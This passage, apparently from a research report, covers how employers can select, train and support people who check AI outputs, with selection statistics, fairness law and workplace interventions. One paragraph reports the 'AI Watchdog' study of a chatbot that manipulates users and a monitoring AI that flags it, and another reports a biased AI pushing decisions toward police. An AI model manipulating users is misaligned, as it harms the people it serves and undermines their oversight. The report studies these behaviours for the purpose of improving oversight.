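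A three-hour test also can't show how someone will work in the sixth month, after the AI has been right for weeks. Applicants who know the batch contains errors and keep coming across them have no time to become complacent.

People try harder when they know they are being tested. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli (1988) compared supermarket cashiers' speed in a test, when they knew they should do their best, with their everyday speed as recorded by the tills, and found that the two were only weakly related. There could well be a similar gap among people who check AI outputs, since much of the skill lies in continuing to look for errors when nobody is watching. A work sample is therefore better at ruling out people who can't find errors than at identifying those who will keep looking for them. Employers can measure everyday performance more directly by planting errors at unannounced times during probation.

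Finally, the test becomes outdated as the AI changes. A new model may stop confusing similar drug names but start leaving out follow-up appointments, and reviewers who were good at catching the old mistakes may miss the new ones. The hospital should compare the errors in its test bank with those in current work, and replace items whenever it changes the system. If it keeps about 20 old items in every version, it can tell whether a drop in scores comes from weaker applicants or a harder test. If applicants match earlier groups on the old items but score lower overall, the new items are probably harder.

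## Setting a cut-off: expected gain, fairness and law

A hospital with 100 applicants for 20 reviewing posts could test everyone and hire the 20 highest scorers. Whether it should depends partly on how many more errors those 20 would catch than 20 people picked at random. To estimate that, the hospital needs to know the test's validity coefficient, the share of applicants it will hire, and how widely applicants vary in checking ability.

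### From a correlation to errors caught

In the 1940s the psychologist Hubert Brogden worked out the average gain from hiring on a test:

gain = r × m × S

Here r is the validity coefficient, m is the average test score of the people hired, in standard deviations above the average applicant, and S is the standard deviation of performance among applicants. If scores follow a normal curve,

m = φ(z) / p

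where p is the selection ratio (the share of applicants hired), z is the cut-off and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point. An employer who hires the top 20% has a cut-off of 0.84. The curve's height there is 0.28, so m is 1.40.

Suppose applicants would catch 70% of errors on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points. A test with a validity of 0.3 would gain 0.3 × 1.40 × 15, or about 6.3 points, so the people hired would catch about 76% of errors. A validity of 0.1 would gain 2.1 points. If the employer hired half of the applicants, m would fall to 0.80 and the gains to 3.6 and 1.2 points.

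| Validity | Gain, hiring 20% | Hires who are below-average checkers | Gain, hiring 50% | Hires who are below-average checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.8 points | 48% | 0.5 points | 49% |
| 0.1 | 2.1 points | 44% | 1.2 points | 47% |
| 0.3 | 6.3 points | 33% | 3.6 points | 40% |
| 0.53 | 11.1 points | 20% | 6.3 points | 32% |

The first row uses the correlation between need for cognition and appropriate reliance in the larger student study by Pitts and colleagues. The last row uses the illustrative figure for a work sample with 30 errors. An employer who uses that work sample to hire half of the applicants gains as much as one who uses a test with a validity of 0.3 to hire a fifth.

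A reviewer who spends two minutes on each output might check 40,000 a year. If 5% are wrong, that is 2,000 errors, and a gain of 6.3 points means catching about 126 more of them, compared with about 17 more for a gain of 0.8 points. If a missed error costs $10 to fix, the larger gain is worth about $1,260 per reviewer per year. If it costs $500, the gain is worth $63,000.

Real gains are usually smaller than those the formula gives, because employers rarely get everyone they want. If half of those offered a job decline, regardless of their scores, the hospital has to make offers to the top 40 to fill its 20 posts. Then m is 0.97 and the gain from a validity of 0.3 is 4.3 points. The gain is the same if the hospital sets a pass mark that 40% of applicants reach and then chooses among them on grounds unrelated to checking.

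Many employers have no pool of applicants. McClune (2026) observes in *AI’s human in the loop means you* that the overseer is usually someone already at the company. If only one person is available, the selection ratio is 1, m is 0, and even a perfect test produces no gain.

The formula also compares the test with hiring at random, but few employers hire that way. A hospital that already tests clinical knowledge should count only what a second test adds. In the earlier invented example, adding an ability test to a knowledge test raised the correlation with catching errors from 0.50 to about 0.51. For an employer that hires the top 20%, that increase is worth about a quarter of a point.

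Finally, people may detect more errors only because they have a lower threshold for flagging outputs. An employer should therefore apply the formula to sensitivity (d′), or to the total cost of misses and false alarms, before paying for a test that may only select sceptics.

### Wrong decisions about individuals

A test can improve the average hire even though the employer still makes many mistakes. When the test's validity is 0.3 and the employer hires the top 20%, a third of the people hired are below-average checkers. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 200 jobs. The employer would hire about 66 of the 200 best checkers by using the test, compared with about 40 by lottery, but would still turn away about two-thirds of them.

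Some of these mistakes come from noise in the test. If its reliability is 0.86, about 30% of the people who score in the top fifth would score below it on a retest. An applicant just below the cut-off is hardly different from one just above it, so a sharp cut-off needs a justification beyond convenience.

How much the mistakes matter depends on what the employer would otherwise do. A large company filling hundreds of posts can accept many wrong decisions in return for a better average. A clinic hiring one reviewer cannot average out a mistake, and would learn more by giving two or three good candidates a longer work sample. An employer can correct a bad hire during probation, but it never finds out which rejected candidates would have been good checkers.

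### Why published validities can mislead

Noise in the outcome measure leaves the expected gain unchanged. In the earlier example, scoring people on only 10 errors cuts the correlation from 0.30 to 0.22 but raises the standard deviation from 15 points to about 20, so the gain is still about 6.3 points (0.22 × 1.40 × 20.3). An employer can therefore use the observed correlation and standard deviation without correcting them for noise, as long as both come from the same measure. Noise in the selection test does lower the gain, because the employer has to hire on the scores people actually get.

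Range restriction also distorts estimates of validity. A correlation is smaller in a group whose members have similar scores, and hiring on a test produces such a group. Suppose the hospital hires the top 20%, waits a year and then correlates their test scores with the errors they catch. Their scores vary only 47% as much as all the applicants' did, so a test with a true validity of 0.30 shows a correlation of about 0.15, which might lead the hospital to drop a useful test.

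Psychologists correct for this with

R = rU / √[1 + r²(U² − 1)]

where r is the correlation among the people hired, R is the estimate for all applicants, and U is the applicants' standard deviation on the test divided by that of the people hired. Here U is 1/0.47, or about 2.1, and the formula turns 0.15 back into 0.30.

The correction can make an estimate worse if U is wrong. Many validity studies are concurrent, meaning that researchers test people who already have the job. Most of those people were hired another way, such as through an interview. If interview ratings correlate only 0.3 with the test, hiring the top 20% of interviewees reduces the spread of test scores by 4%, and U is about 1.04. Applying a U of 2.1 to such a study would turn a correct validity estimate of 0.30 into 0.56.

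Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that earlier meta-analyses of hiring tests made this kind of mistake. They recommend leaving concurrent studies uncorrected unless researchers have a credible figure for U. On their revised estimates, general cognitive ability correlates at 0.31 with job performance, compared with the 0.51 that textbooks had long quoted. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same job-related questions, had the highest correlation at 0.42, followed by job knowledge tests at 0.40. Work samples were at 0.33. They concluded that selection methods remain useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought.

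Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged the grounds for leaving concurrent studies uncorrected. Critics also object that the re-analysis doesn't adjust for job complexity, even though cognitive ability tends to predict performance better in complex work.

The dispute about range restriction depends on how the people in those studies got their jobs, which many old studies don't record. If their employers had hired the top 20% on something that correlates 0.7 with the test, U (the test's standard deviation among applicants divided by that among hires) would be about 1.27, and an observed correlation of 0.25 should be corrected to 0.31. If they had hired the top 20% on an interview that correlates only 0.3 with the test, it should be corrected to 0.26. The recommendation not to correct is cautious when U is unknown, but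 following it will sometimes give too low a figure.

Using a validity of 0.51 instead of 0.31 raises the expected gain from 6.5 points to 10.7. But both validities mostly describe how well tests predict supervisors' ratings of a person's whole performance. They don't describe how well tests predict who catches an AI's errors, and the experiments with faulty aids gave weaker and less consistent results. The validities of 0.40 or more that Brady and colleagues cite for general mental ability also come from meta-analyses that predate the re-analysis. An employer should give more weight to a modest correlation from its own reviewers than to either side's average.

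### Questionnaires when a job depends on them

Nearly all the research on need for cognition and trust used volunteers who had no reason to lie. Applicants do, and they can easily fake a high need for cognition by disagreeing with statements such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun."

Exaggeration changes the ranking only when some applicants exaggerate more than others. Suppose a fifth of applicants raise their scores by one standard deviation, everyone else answers honestly, and the employer hires the top 20%. The exaggerators then get about 46% of the jobs. Each of them has a 46% chance of being hired, compared with 14% for an honest applicant.

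If exaggerating is unrelated to checking skill, it lowers the average gain only slightly, from 6.3 points to about 5.7 with a validity of 0.3. Exaggerating is therefore mostly unfair to honest applicants, unless the people who exaggerate are also worse at checking. They might be, since an overseer has to report what they actually found, but that would need evidence.

Real applicants do seem to adjust their answers to look better. Birkeland and colleagues (2006) pooled studies comparing applicants with non-applicants and found that applicants scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness but only 0.13 higher on openness, the broad trait closest to need for cognition. The pattern changed with the job, which suggests that people exaggerate whatever they think the job needs. Applicants for a job scrutinising AI outputs could easily guess that it needs careful thinking, so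 they may exaggerate their need for cognition more than the small difference in openness suggests.

Applicants may also exaggerate in opposite directions on trust questionnaires, because they may disagree about which answer the employer wants. Someone applying to a company that sells AI tools may claim to love them, while someone who has read about AI inventing citations may claim to suspect everything. No simple adjustment can remove the noise this adds.

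Warning applicants not to fake, or making them choose between two equally attractive statements, may reduce faking, but neither makes a weak predictor strong. An employer that still wants to use a questionnaire should validate it on applicants whose answers affect whether they are selected.

### Two groups and one cut-off

A cut-off can exclude many more people from one group than from another even when the difference in average scores looks moderate. Suppose two groups' average test scores differ by half a standard deviation and the spread of scores is the same in both. If 30% of the higher-scoring group pass, about 15% of the other group do, and the ratio of the two pass rates is about 0.51.

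Adverse impact is a substantially lower pass rate for one protected group than for another. The usual American standard, the four-fifths guideline, treats a group's pass rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. This ratio depends on the cut-off as well as on the difference between the groups' average scores.

| Higher-scoring group who pass | Other group who pass | Ratio |
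|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0.37 |
| 30% | 15% | 0.51 |
| 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| 80% | 63% | 0.79 |

To reach a ratio of 0.80, the employer would have to let about 81% of the higher-scoring group pass. But a cut-off that lets 80% of all applicants through gains only 1.6 points when the validity is 0.3. So the employer can't have both a demanding cut-off on this test and similar pass rates for the two groups.

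The ratio is also unreliable when there are few applicants. If 6 of 20 applicants pass in one group and 3 of 20 in the other, the ratio is 0.50, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 45% of the time. With 200 applicants in each group, the same difference in pass rates would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

A test with low validity can exclude members of a lower-scoring group far out of proportion to any difference in how well they would do the job. With a validity of 0.3, a gap of 0.5 standard deviations in test scores predicts a gap of only 0.15 standard deviations in detection rates, or about 2 percentage points. If the groups differed by just that much and the employer could hire on true detection rates, 25% of the lower-scoring group would pass when 30% of the other group did. The ratio of pass rates would be 0.83, compared with 0.51 using the test.

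A gap of half a standard deviation is plausible for tests of reasoning. Roth and colleagues (2001) pooled American studies of general ability tests and found that white applicants scored about one standard deviation higher than Black applicants on average, with smaller gaps among people applying for the same job. Timed tests can also count against older people. In Leidheiser's experiment, adults aged about 70 scored far below students on a working memory test but did equally well when the ranked aid was wrong. An employer who screened on that test would have rejected the older adults with no gain in catching the aid's errors.

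The revised validities make this trade-off easier. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) discusses what they mean for employers. If ability tests predict performance less well than psychologists had thought, an employer gives up less by reducing their weight in favour of a structured interview or a test of the job itself. The employer should still measure the gap between groups on the replacement, because a work sample can have adverse impact too.

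### Reviewers who miss the same errors

Some employers have two people check each output. The second reviewer helps only with errors that the first misses, so the pair's performance depends on whether they miss different errors.

Suppose half of an AI's errors are invented details and half are omissions. Reviewers A and B each catch 90% of inventions and 50% of omissions, while C catches 50% of inventions and 90% of omissions. All three catch 70% overall. If their misses are independent within each error type, A and B together let through 13% of errors, but A and C let through only 5%. Two better reviewers who each caught 95% of inventions and 60% of omissions would still let through about 8%.

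A hiring test that reports only a total score can't distinguish A from C. If most of its items are inventions, it will also tend to select people like A. An employer can avoid this by scoring each type of error separately and choosing a second reviewer who catches the errors the first one misses.

Screening for a trait might make a team's blind spots more alike, but no published experiment appears to have tested this. The effect is probably small for need for cognition or trust, because these traits predict detection too weakly to make people's misses very similar. Shared training seems a bigger risk. For example, two pharmacists may both spot a wrong dose but overlook a missing referral. Even a varied team may miss the same errors as the AI, since Berger and colleagues found that cases that misled the AI often misled people too.

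### What American law allows

No federal law requires employers to screen overseers for these traits, and none bans trait tests in general. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but allows professionally developed ability tests if they aren't designed or used to discriminate. The difficult cases involve disparate impact, where a test treats everyone alike but excludes people from one group more often.

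The Supreme Court recognised this kind of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test, and neither was significantly related to performance in the jobs. Since 1991 the statute has set out three steps. First, the applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

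An employer would find it hard to defend a reasoning test for an oversight post in the second step if the test had a large score gap between groups and little evidence that it predicts good oversight. In the third step, a challenger might also defeat the test by proposing a work sample as the alternative.

The four-fifths guideline comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The Guidelines treat a test with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. Accepted methods include criterion-related evidence, which shows that scores predict important parts of the work, and content evidence, which shows that the test is representative of the job. Content evidence suits a test made of discharge summaries containing realistic errors. A need for cognition questionnaire doesn't resemble the work, so the employer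 would need data, probably from hundreds of reviewers, on how scores relate to errors caught.

Federal enforcement has weakened since April 2025, when President Trump told agencies in Executive Order 14281 to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Associated Press reported that in September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, told its offices to close charges based only on disparate impact. The EEOC's enforcement plan now puts intentional discrimination first, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission*.

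In June 2026 the Justice Department went further, and its Office of Legal Counsel called the Guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Its lawyers reason that employers will make decisions by race to avoid being sued over statistical disparities. They would presume aptitude tests to be job-related and allow liability only for irrational or arbitrary practices. They also consider the Guidelines' paperwork excessive, counting 34 "essential" requirements for documenting a criterion-related study and 19 for content evidence.

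Former leaders of the agency dispute this reading. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the bans on intentional discrimination and disparate impact as compatible, and that the Justice Department relies heavily on a concurrence that Justice Scalia wrote alone. The department's opinion guides federal agencies, but it can't amend the statute and doesn't bind courts.

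Federal agencies are moving to drop the Guidelines. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring rules for the federal civil service, has removed references to them from its regulations (OPM, 2026). Federal agencies must still use job-related procedures, and the change has limited effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). In October the EEOC's proposal to rescind the Guidelines was at the White House for review, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

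SIOP, the professional society for psychologists who design hiring tests, defends the Guidelines in *The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2025) as a clear, research-supported framework and warns that scrapping them without a replacement would undermine hiring on merit. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that disparate-impact liability will remain whatever happens to the Guidelines. Rejected applicants can still sue under the statute, and state laws may give them further claims. An employer would be unwise to drop its validity evidence just because federal agencies have stopped asking for it, especially since it needs the same evidence to know whether the test works.

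An employer that finds a gap has limited ways to respond. Since 1991 Title VII has banned adjusting test scores, or using different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Throwing out the results can also be illegal. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held that this was discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. Comparing tests and cut-offs is safest during a trial on current staff, before any applicant's job depends on the result.

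Age falls under a separate law, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under it in 2005, and the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left them alone. Two federal appeals courts have held that these claims protect employees but not job applicants. A 60-year-old who fails a timed attention test may therefore have a claim when seeking an internal transfer but not when applying from outside.

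### Disability and genetic information

The Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from requiring a medical examination before making a conditional job offer. EEOC guidance treats a psychological test as medical if it is designed to reveal a mental disorder, but not if it only measures traits such as honesty or habits. Ordinary questionnaires on need for cognition or trust should therefore be allowed, but an employer's claimed purpose doesn't by itself decide whether a test is medical. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court held that a personality inventory widely used in psychiatric diagnosis was a medical examination, although the company said it used the test only to measure personality traits.

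Attention tests need more care, since psychologists also use some of them to assess attention disorders. An employer should choose a version made for hiring and shouldn't ask anyone to interpret the scores as signs of a condition. Even a non-medical test can be unlawful if it screens out people with disabilities for reasons unrelated to the job. For instance, a colour-blind applicant may do badly on a Stroop test, although checking a contract doesn't require colour vision. Employers must also make reasonable adjustments, such as extra time for an applicant with dyslexia when speed isn't essential to the work.

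Companies that supply tests can be drawn into disputes too. In April 2026 the EEOC went to court to enforce two subpoenas against Psychological Dimensions, which had assessed applicants to a Colorado sheriff's office. One demand was for the assessments of everyone since January 2020 who had answered yes to certain questions, including whether they had ever experienced sexual harassment at work (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, *EEOC v. Psychological Dimensions*, 2026). The court refused on 3 June because the request went beyond the original complaint, which concerned a psychological interview after a job offer, according to DCI Consulting's *When Pre-Employment Assessments Trigger EEOC Scrutiny* (2026). The EEOC appealed in September (Elletson, *EEOC Turns To 10th Circ. In Subpoena Enforcement Fight*, 2026). The case concerns the agency's power to investigate, and the court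 hasn't decided whether the test was lawful, but the dispute is a reason not to ask applicants for personal information that the job doesn't require.

The clearest legal prohibition is on genetic screening. Title II of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act forbids employers to use genetic information in hiring and, with narrow exceptions, to request or buy it. Genetic information includes family medical history. An employer can't screen applicants for the DBH variants that Parasuraman and colleagues studied, however well those variants might predict resistance to wrong advice. According to EEOC (2026), the agency can issue binding rules under this law and under the disability and age laws, but under Title VII it can make rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting.

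### What EU law asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating who may oversee AI, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education or credit scoring. These rules generally don't cover a law firm checking its own AI-drafted briefs.

Article 14 mainly governs how a provider builds a system. The people who oversee it must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

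The Act doesn't define competence by a score or name any trait. An employer could use a trait test as part of its selection, but a high need for cognition wouldn't show that someone can interpret a credit-scoring system. A work sample comes much closer to what Article 26 describes. Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that organisations may justify their choices after the fact. Test results from before the appointment would be more convincing than an explanation written after an accident.

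The Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police and border work. The rule doesn't require the verifiers to have different strengths, so two people who miss the same false matches could satisfy it.

Most of these duties don't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) gives the new dates.

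| System | Date the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, including those for employment, education and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The original Act used the 2030 date as the final deadline for public authorities' older systems, so a public body buying a new system should check which date applies. The Omnibus also softened the general duty to make sure staff understand AI. Cooley explains that the Commission and member states must now "support and facilitate" companies' efforts, which leaves companies with less to prove.

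EU equality law also applies to the hiring test itself. It forbids a neutral test that puts a group at a particular disadvantage unless the employer has a legitimate aim and the test is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue it. The rule covers age, disability, sex, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation. It has no general four-fifths threshold, so an employer can't rely on a ratio above 0.80 for protection.

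More rules apply if AI runs the test. The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk, so from December 2027 an employer who uses one must, among other things, tell applicants about it and monitor how it works. A questionnaire that software scores with a fixed key isn't AI under the Act. EU data protection law already restricts rejecting applicants through fully automated decisions.

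The Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. Software that judged from an applicant's face whether they were bored or anxious while checking documents would probably break this rule. Systems may infer physical states such as fatigue, but Langer and colleagues ask what happens when fatigue is a symptom of depression. Eye tracking that only records where someone looks seems to fall outside the ban, although an AI that used those records to score applicants would still be high-risk. A hospital that used such an AI to select reviewers would also have to appoint a competent person to oversee it.

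## Changing the work instead of choosing the people

A hospital can change how its reviewers work even if it has no applicants to choose from. Hospitals with plenty of applicants also have reason to start there, because bad conditions lead nearly everyone, including experts, to over-rely on AI.

### Why conditions come first

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether a mental health crisis called for medical help or the police. Without AI advice, their choices showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI only flagged something about the case, without a recommendation, both groups kept to their original, unbiased choices. Rewording the advice therefore protected against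 the AI's bias better than choosing clinicians over non-experts would have.

Experts also miss many errors when their only job is to check. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts judged an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. They caught 29% of errors when the AI's rating was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people caught more failures when automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

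There is also a limit to how much selection can improve detection. If detection rates have a standard deviation of 15 points and an employer hires the top fifth of applicants, even a perfect test would raise detection by only 21 points, according to the expected-gain formula. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, pay and immediate feedback raised the share of faulty advice that people overrode by 22 points. Changing working conditions also affects existing staff, not just new hires.

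### People still differ under the same conditions

One objection to changing the work is that good conditions don't make everyone equally good. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for both sides in *Designing Against Deskilling*. They asked 704 adults in the UK to practise fraction arithmetic on ten problems, then take a six-question test alone. During practice, most had a chatbot that offered guidance but gave the full answer only on request.

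The researchers tried two ways of getting people to do more of the work themselves. The first was metacognitive feedback, which is meant to help people monitor their own thinking. After each problem, people got a short note describing what they had asked the chatbot for, what this meant for their practice, and something to watch for on the next problem. The notes never told anyone to use the chatbot less. The second was a reward scheme, in which a right answer earned 10 points if the person had asked for no help or only guidance, and 1 point if they had asked for the answer.

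Feedback reduced how often people requested the full answer by 5.1 percentage points, from about 16.5% of problems to 11.5%. Test scores rose by 5.3 points (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 10.7). The researchers had predicted the direction in advance, and the result was significant on a one-sided test. The reward points, which had no cash value, made no significant difference to either outcome.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about oversight, because nobody in it had to catch an AI's errors. The equivalent for a reviewer might be a note that they had approved the last six summaries without opening the patient's record, but Maier and colleagues didn't test anything like that.

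After the researchers controlled for the problem and the type of help, differences between people accounted for 82% of the remaining variation in requests for full answers. More than 60% of participants with a chatbot never requested a full answer, while others did so repeatedly. But each person took part only once, and some of the difference probably reflects their skill with fractions, so the 82% doesn't measure a lasting trait.

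Questionnaires captured little of this difference. Each extra point on the need for cognition scale roughly halved the odds of requesting an answer (odds ratio 0.52). If scores varied as much as in Cau and Spano's sample, this corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.13 with people's underlying tendency to request one, which would explain less than 2% of the variation between people. Propensity to trust predicted neither requests nor test scores. The best of the three predictors was a single question about how confident people were that they could do the task without AI (odds ratio 0.32 per point). The reply is therefore right that people differ, but it supports testing applicants on the task more than screening them for traits.

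### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means designing a screen so that people have to think before they can accept an AI's answer. The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 experiment in which 199 participants swapped ingredients in meals. Some saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation or a confidence level. In the forcing designs, people had to click to see the suggestion, choose an answer before seeing it, or wait for it.

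When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to replace, forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48% and raised correct choices from 8% to 27%. People with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's errors.

Overall accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without (56%), although people did much better when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on its correct suggestions from about 72% to 67%. On those figures, people became somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad ones (sensitivity, d′, rose from about 0.2 to 0.5) and more willing to reject both (response bias, c, fell from about 0.5 to 0.2).

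That trade would look worse in most jobs. If an AI made 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, the same changes would give about 10 more correct decisions on the wrong outputs and 48 fewer on the right ones. Forcing would then pay only if a missed error cost about five times as much as a false alarm. (The estimate is rough, because it relies on small differences between rounded averages.)

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats people as weighing the effort of thinking against what they expect to gain from it. On this view, forcing makes them spend some of that effort whether they want to or not, which they might resent. In the meal experiment, when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes an expert who expects professionals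 in medicine and law to tolerate more friction than consumers do.

Later tests have been less encouraging:

- *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tried to make people think by giving them only part of an explanation. In two studies, with 264 and 210 people, this reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but a full explanation worked better.
- Ghosh and colleagues had reviewers identify the assumptions behind an AI's plan, consider what would happen if a key step changed, or do both. None of the three reduced over-reliance significantly compared with no prompt. The assumptions prompt did significantly better than the what-if prompt, although users thought the what-if prompt was more helpful.

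In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a manipulative chatbot. A second AI monitored the conversation and showed a cue when it detected manipulation. The cue cut compliance with the chatbot's recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%. Also requiring people to write a response had no detectable benefit, though groups of 30 are too small to rule out a modest one. The result covers only manipulative recommendations, so it doesn't show whether the cue would also make people less likely to follow good ones.

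A plain warning takes even less effort. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute told people in a medical task how often the AI was wrong. Presenting the figure as a risk of error worked better than as a level of accuracy. An employer could reasonably try a warning or a well-timed cue before making reviewers fill in a form for every output.

### Training with planted failures

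Letting people see a system fail is much more effective than telling them it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid alerted the students to faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, it missed two of ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

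The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of those who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. When the aid later missed another fault, 22% and 18% overlooked it. The first group had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training, where a failure can do no harm. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, also found that an aid's failures affect people more strongly than its successes.

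The lesson didn't carry over to other kinds of error. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't look harder for faults while the aid was silent. A hospital should therefore train reviewers on both omissions and invented details. It should also repeat the training, since the students took the test straight afterwards and the effect may fade.

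Students' responses to the wrong diagnosis also provide evidence for selection. Those who caught the error had looked at 89% of the relevant readings when checking the earlier, correct diagnoses, compared with 49% for those who missed it. This difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.65 (95% confidence interval about 0.3 to 0.8). Only about six students caught the error, so the estimate is uncertain, but how people check good outputs looks like a far better predictor than any questionnaire. It isn't perfect, because a fifth of those who followed the wrong advice had looked at everything they needed to refute it.

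### Workload and shift length

The case for limiting reviewers' workload is strong, although most of the evidence comes from older kinds of monitoring. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* links complacency to the kind of competing task a reviewer has when they also answer the phone.

*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites research going back to the 1940s showing that people get worse at noticing rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watch. In the best-known of these experiments, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps. Their detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points after the first half-hour.

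Reading summaries is more varied than watching a clock hand, so a half-hour limit may be too strict for reviewers. An employer can find its own limit by comparing how many planted errors its staff catch early and late in a shift.

Giving each person fewer outputs to check costs money, but an employer can also direct reviewers' attention better. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, participants preferred to focus on the AI's known weaknesses and borderline cases rather than check every answer. This only works if someone keeps the list of weaknesses up to date, and it offers little protection against new kinds of error in the remaining outputs.

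### Do interventions help the people a test would pick?

Selection and better conditions are worth combining if each adds to what the other achieves. In the expected-gain formula, the benefit of selection depends on how much people differ. If detection rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, hiring the top fifth of applicants on the illustrative work sample, which has a validity of 0.53, raises the expected detection rate by about 11 points.

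If an intervention helps weak reviewers most and narrows the standard deviation to 10, the gain from selection falls to about 7 points, so the two partly substitute for each other. If it helps strong reviewers most and widens the standard deviation to 18, the gain rises to about 13. If it helps everyone equally, the two gains simply add up. (These figures assume that the test's validity stays the same.)

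*To Trust or to Think* is the usual source for the claim that cognitive forcing helps people with a high need for cognition the most. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* and the Communications of the ACM article both repeat it. The table gives the results for the questions the AI got wrong.

| | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
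| Followed the AI, without forcing | 77% | 50% |
| Followed the AI, with forcing | 57% | 37% |
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, without forcing | 8% | 9% |
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, with forcing | 29% | 26% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, without forcing | 2% | 3% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, with forcing | 11% | 6% |

High scorers over-relied more at first, mainly because low scorers more often made a different mistake of their own. The two groups gained about the same on choosing the right ingredient to replace, 21 and 17 points. The claim that high scorers benefited more rests mostly on the last two rows, where only their improvement was significant. But significance in one group and not the other doesn't show that the groups differ. The gains differed by 6 points, with a standard error of roughly 4, so chance could explain the gap.

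Later evidence doesn't settle the matter. People with a high need for cognition gained more from the explanations in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. Maier and colleagues found no evidence that need for cognition, trust or confidence changed the effect of their feedback, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction.

Comparing people who do well on a work sample with people who do badly would be more useful to employers, but none of these experiments did so. An employer could make this comparison by testing its reviewers, giving a random half of them feedback, and testing everyone again. Until then, it is reasonable to assume that the gains from selecting people and from changing the work roughly add up.

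### Whether a person who sees an error can act on it

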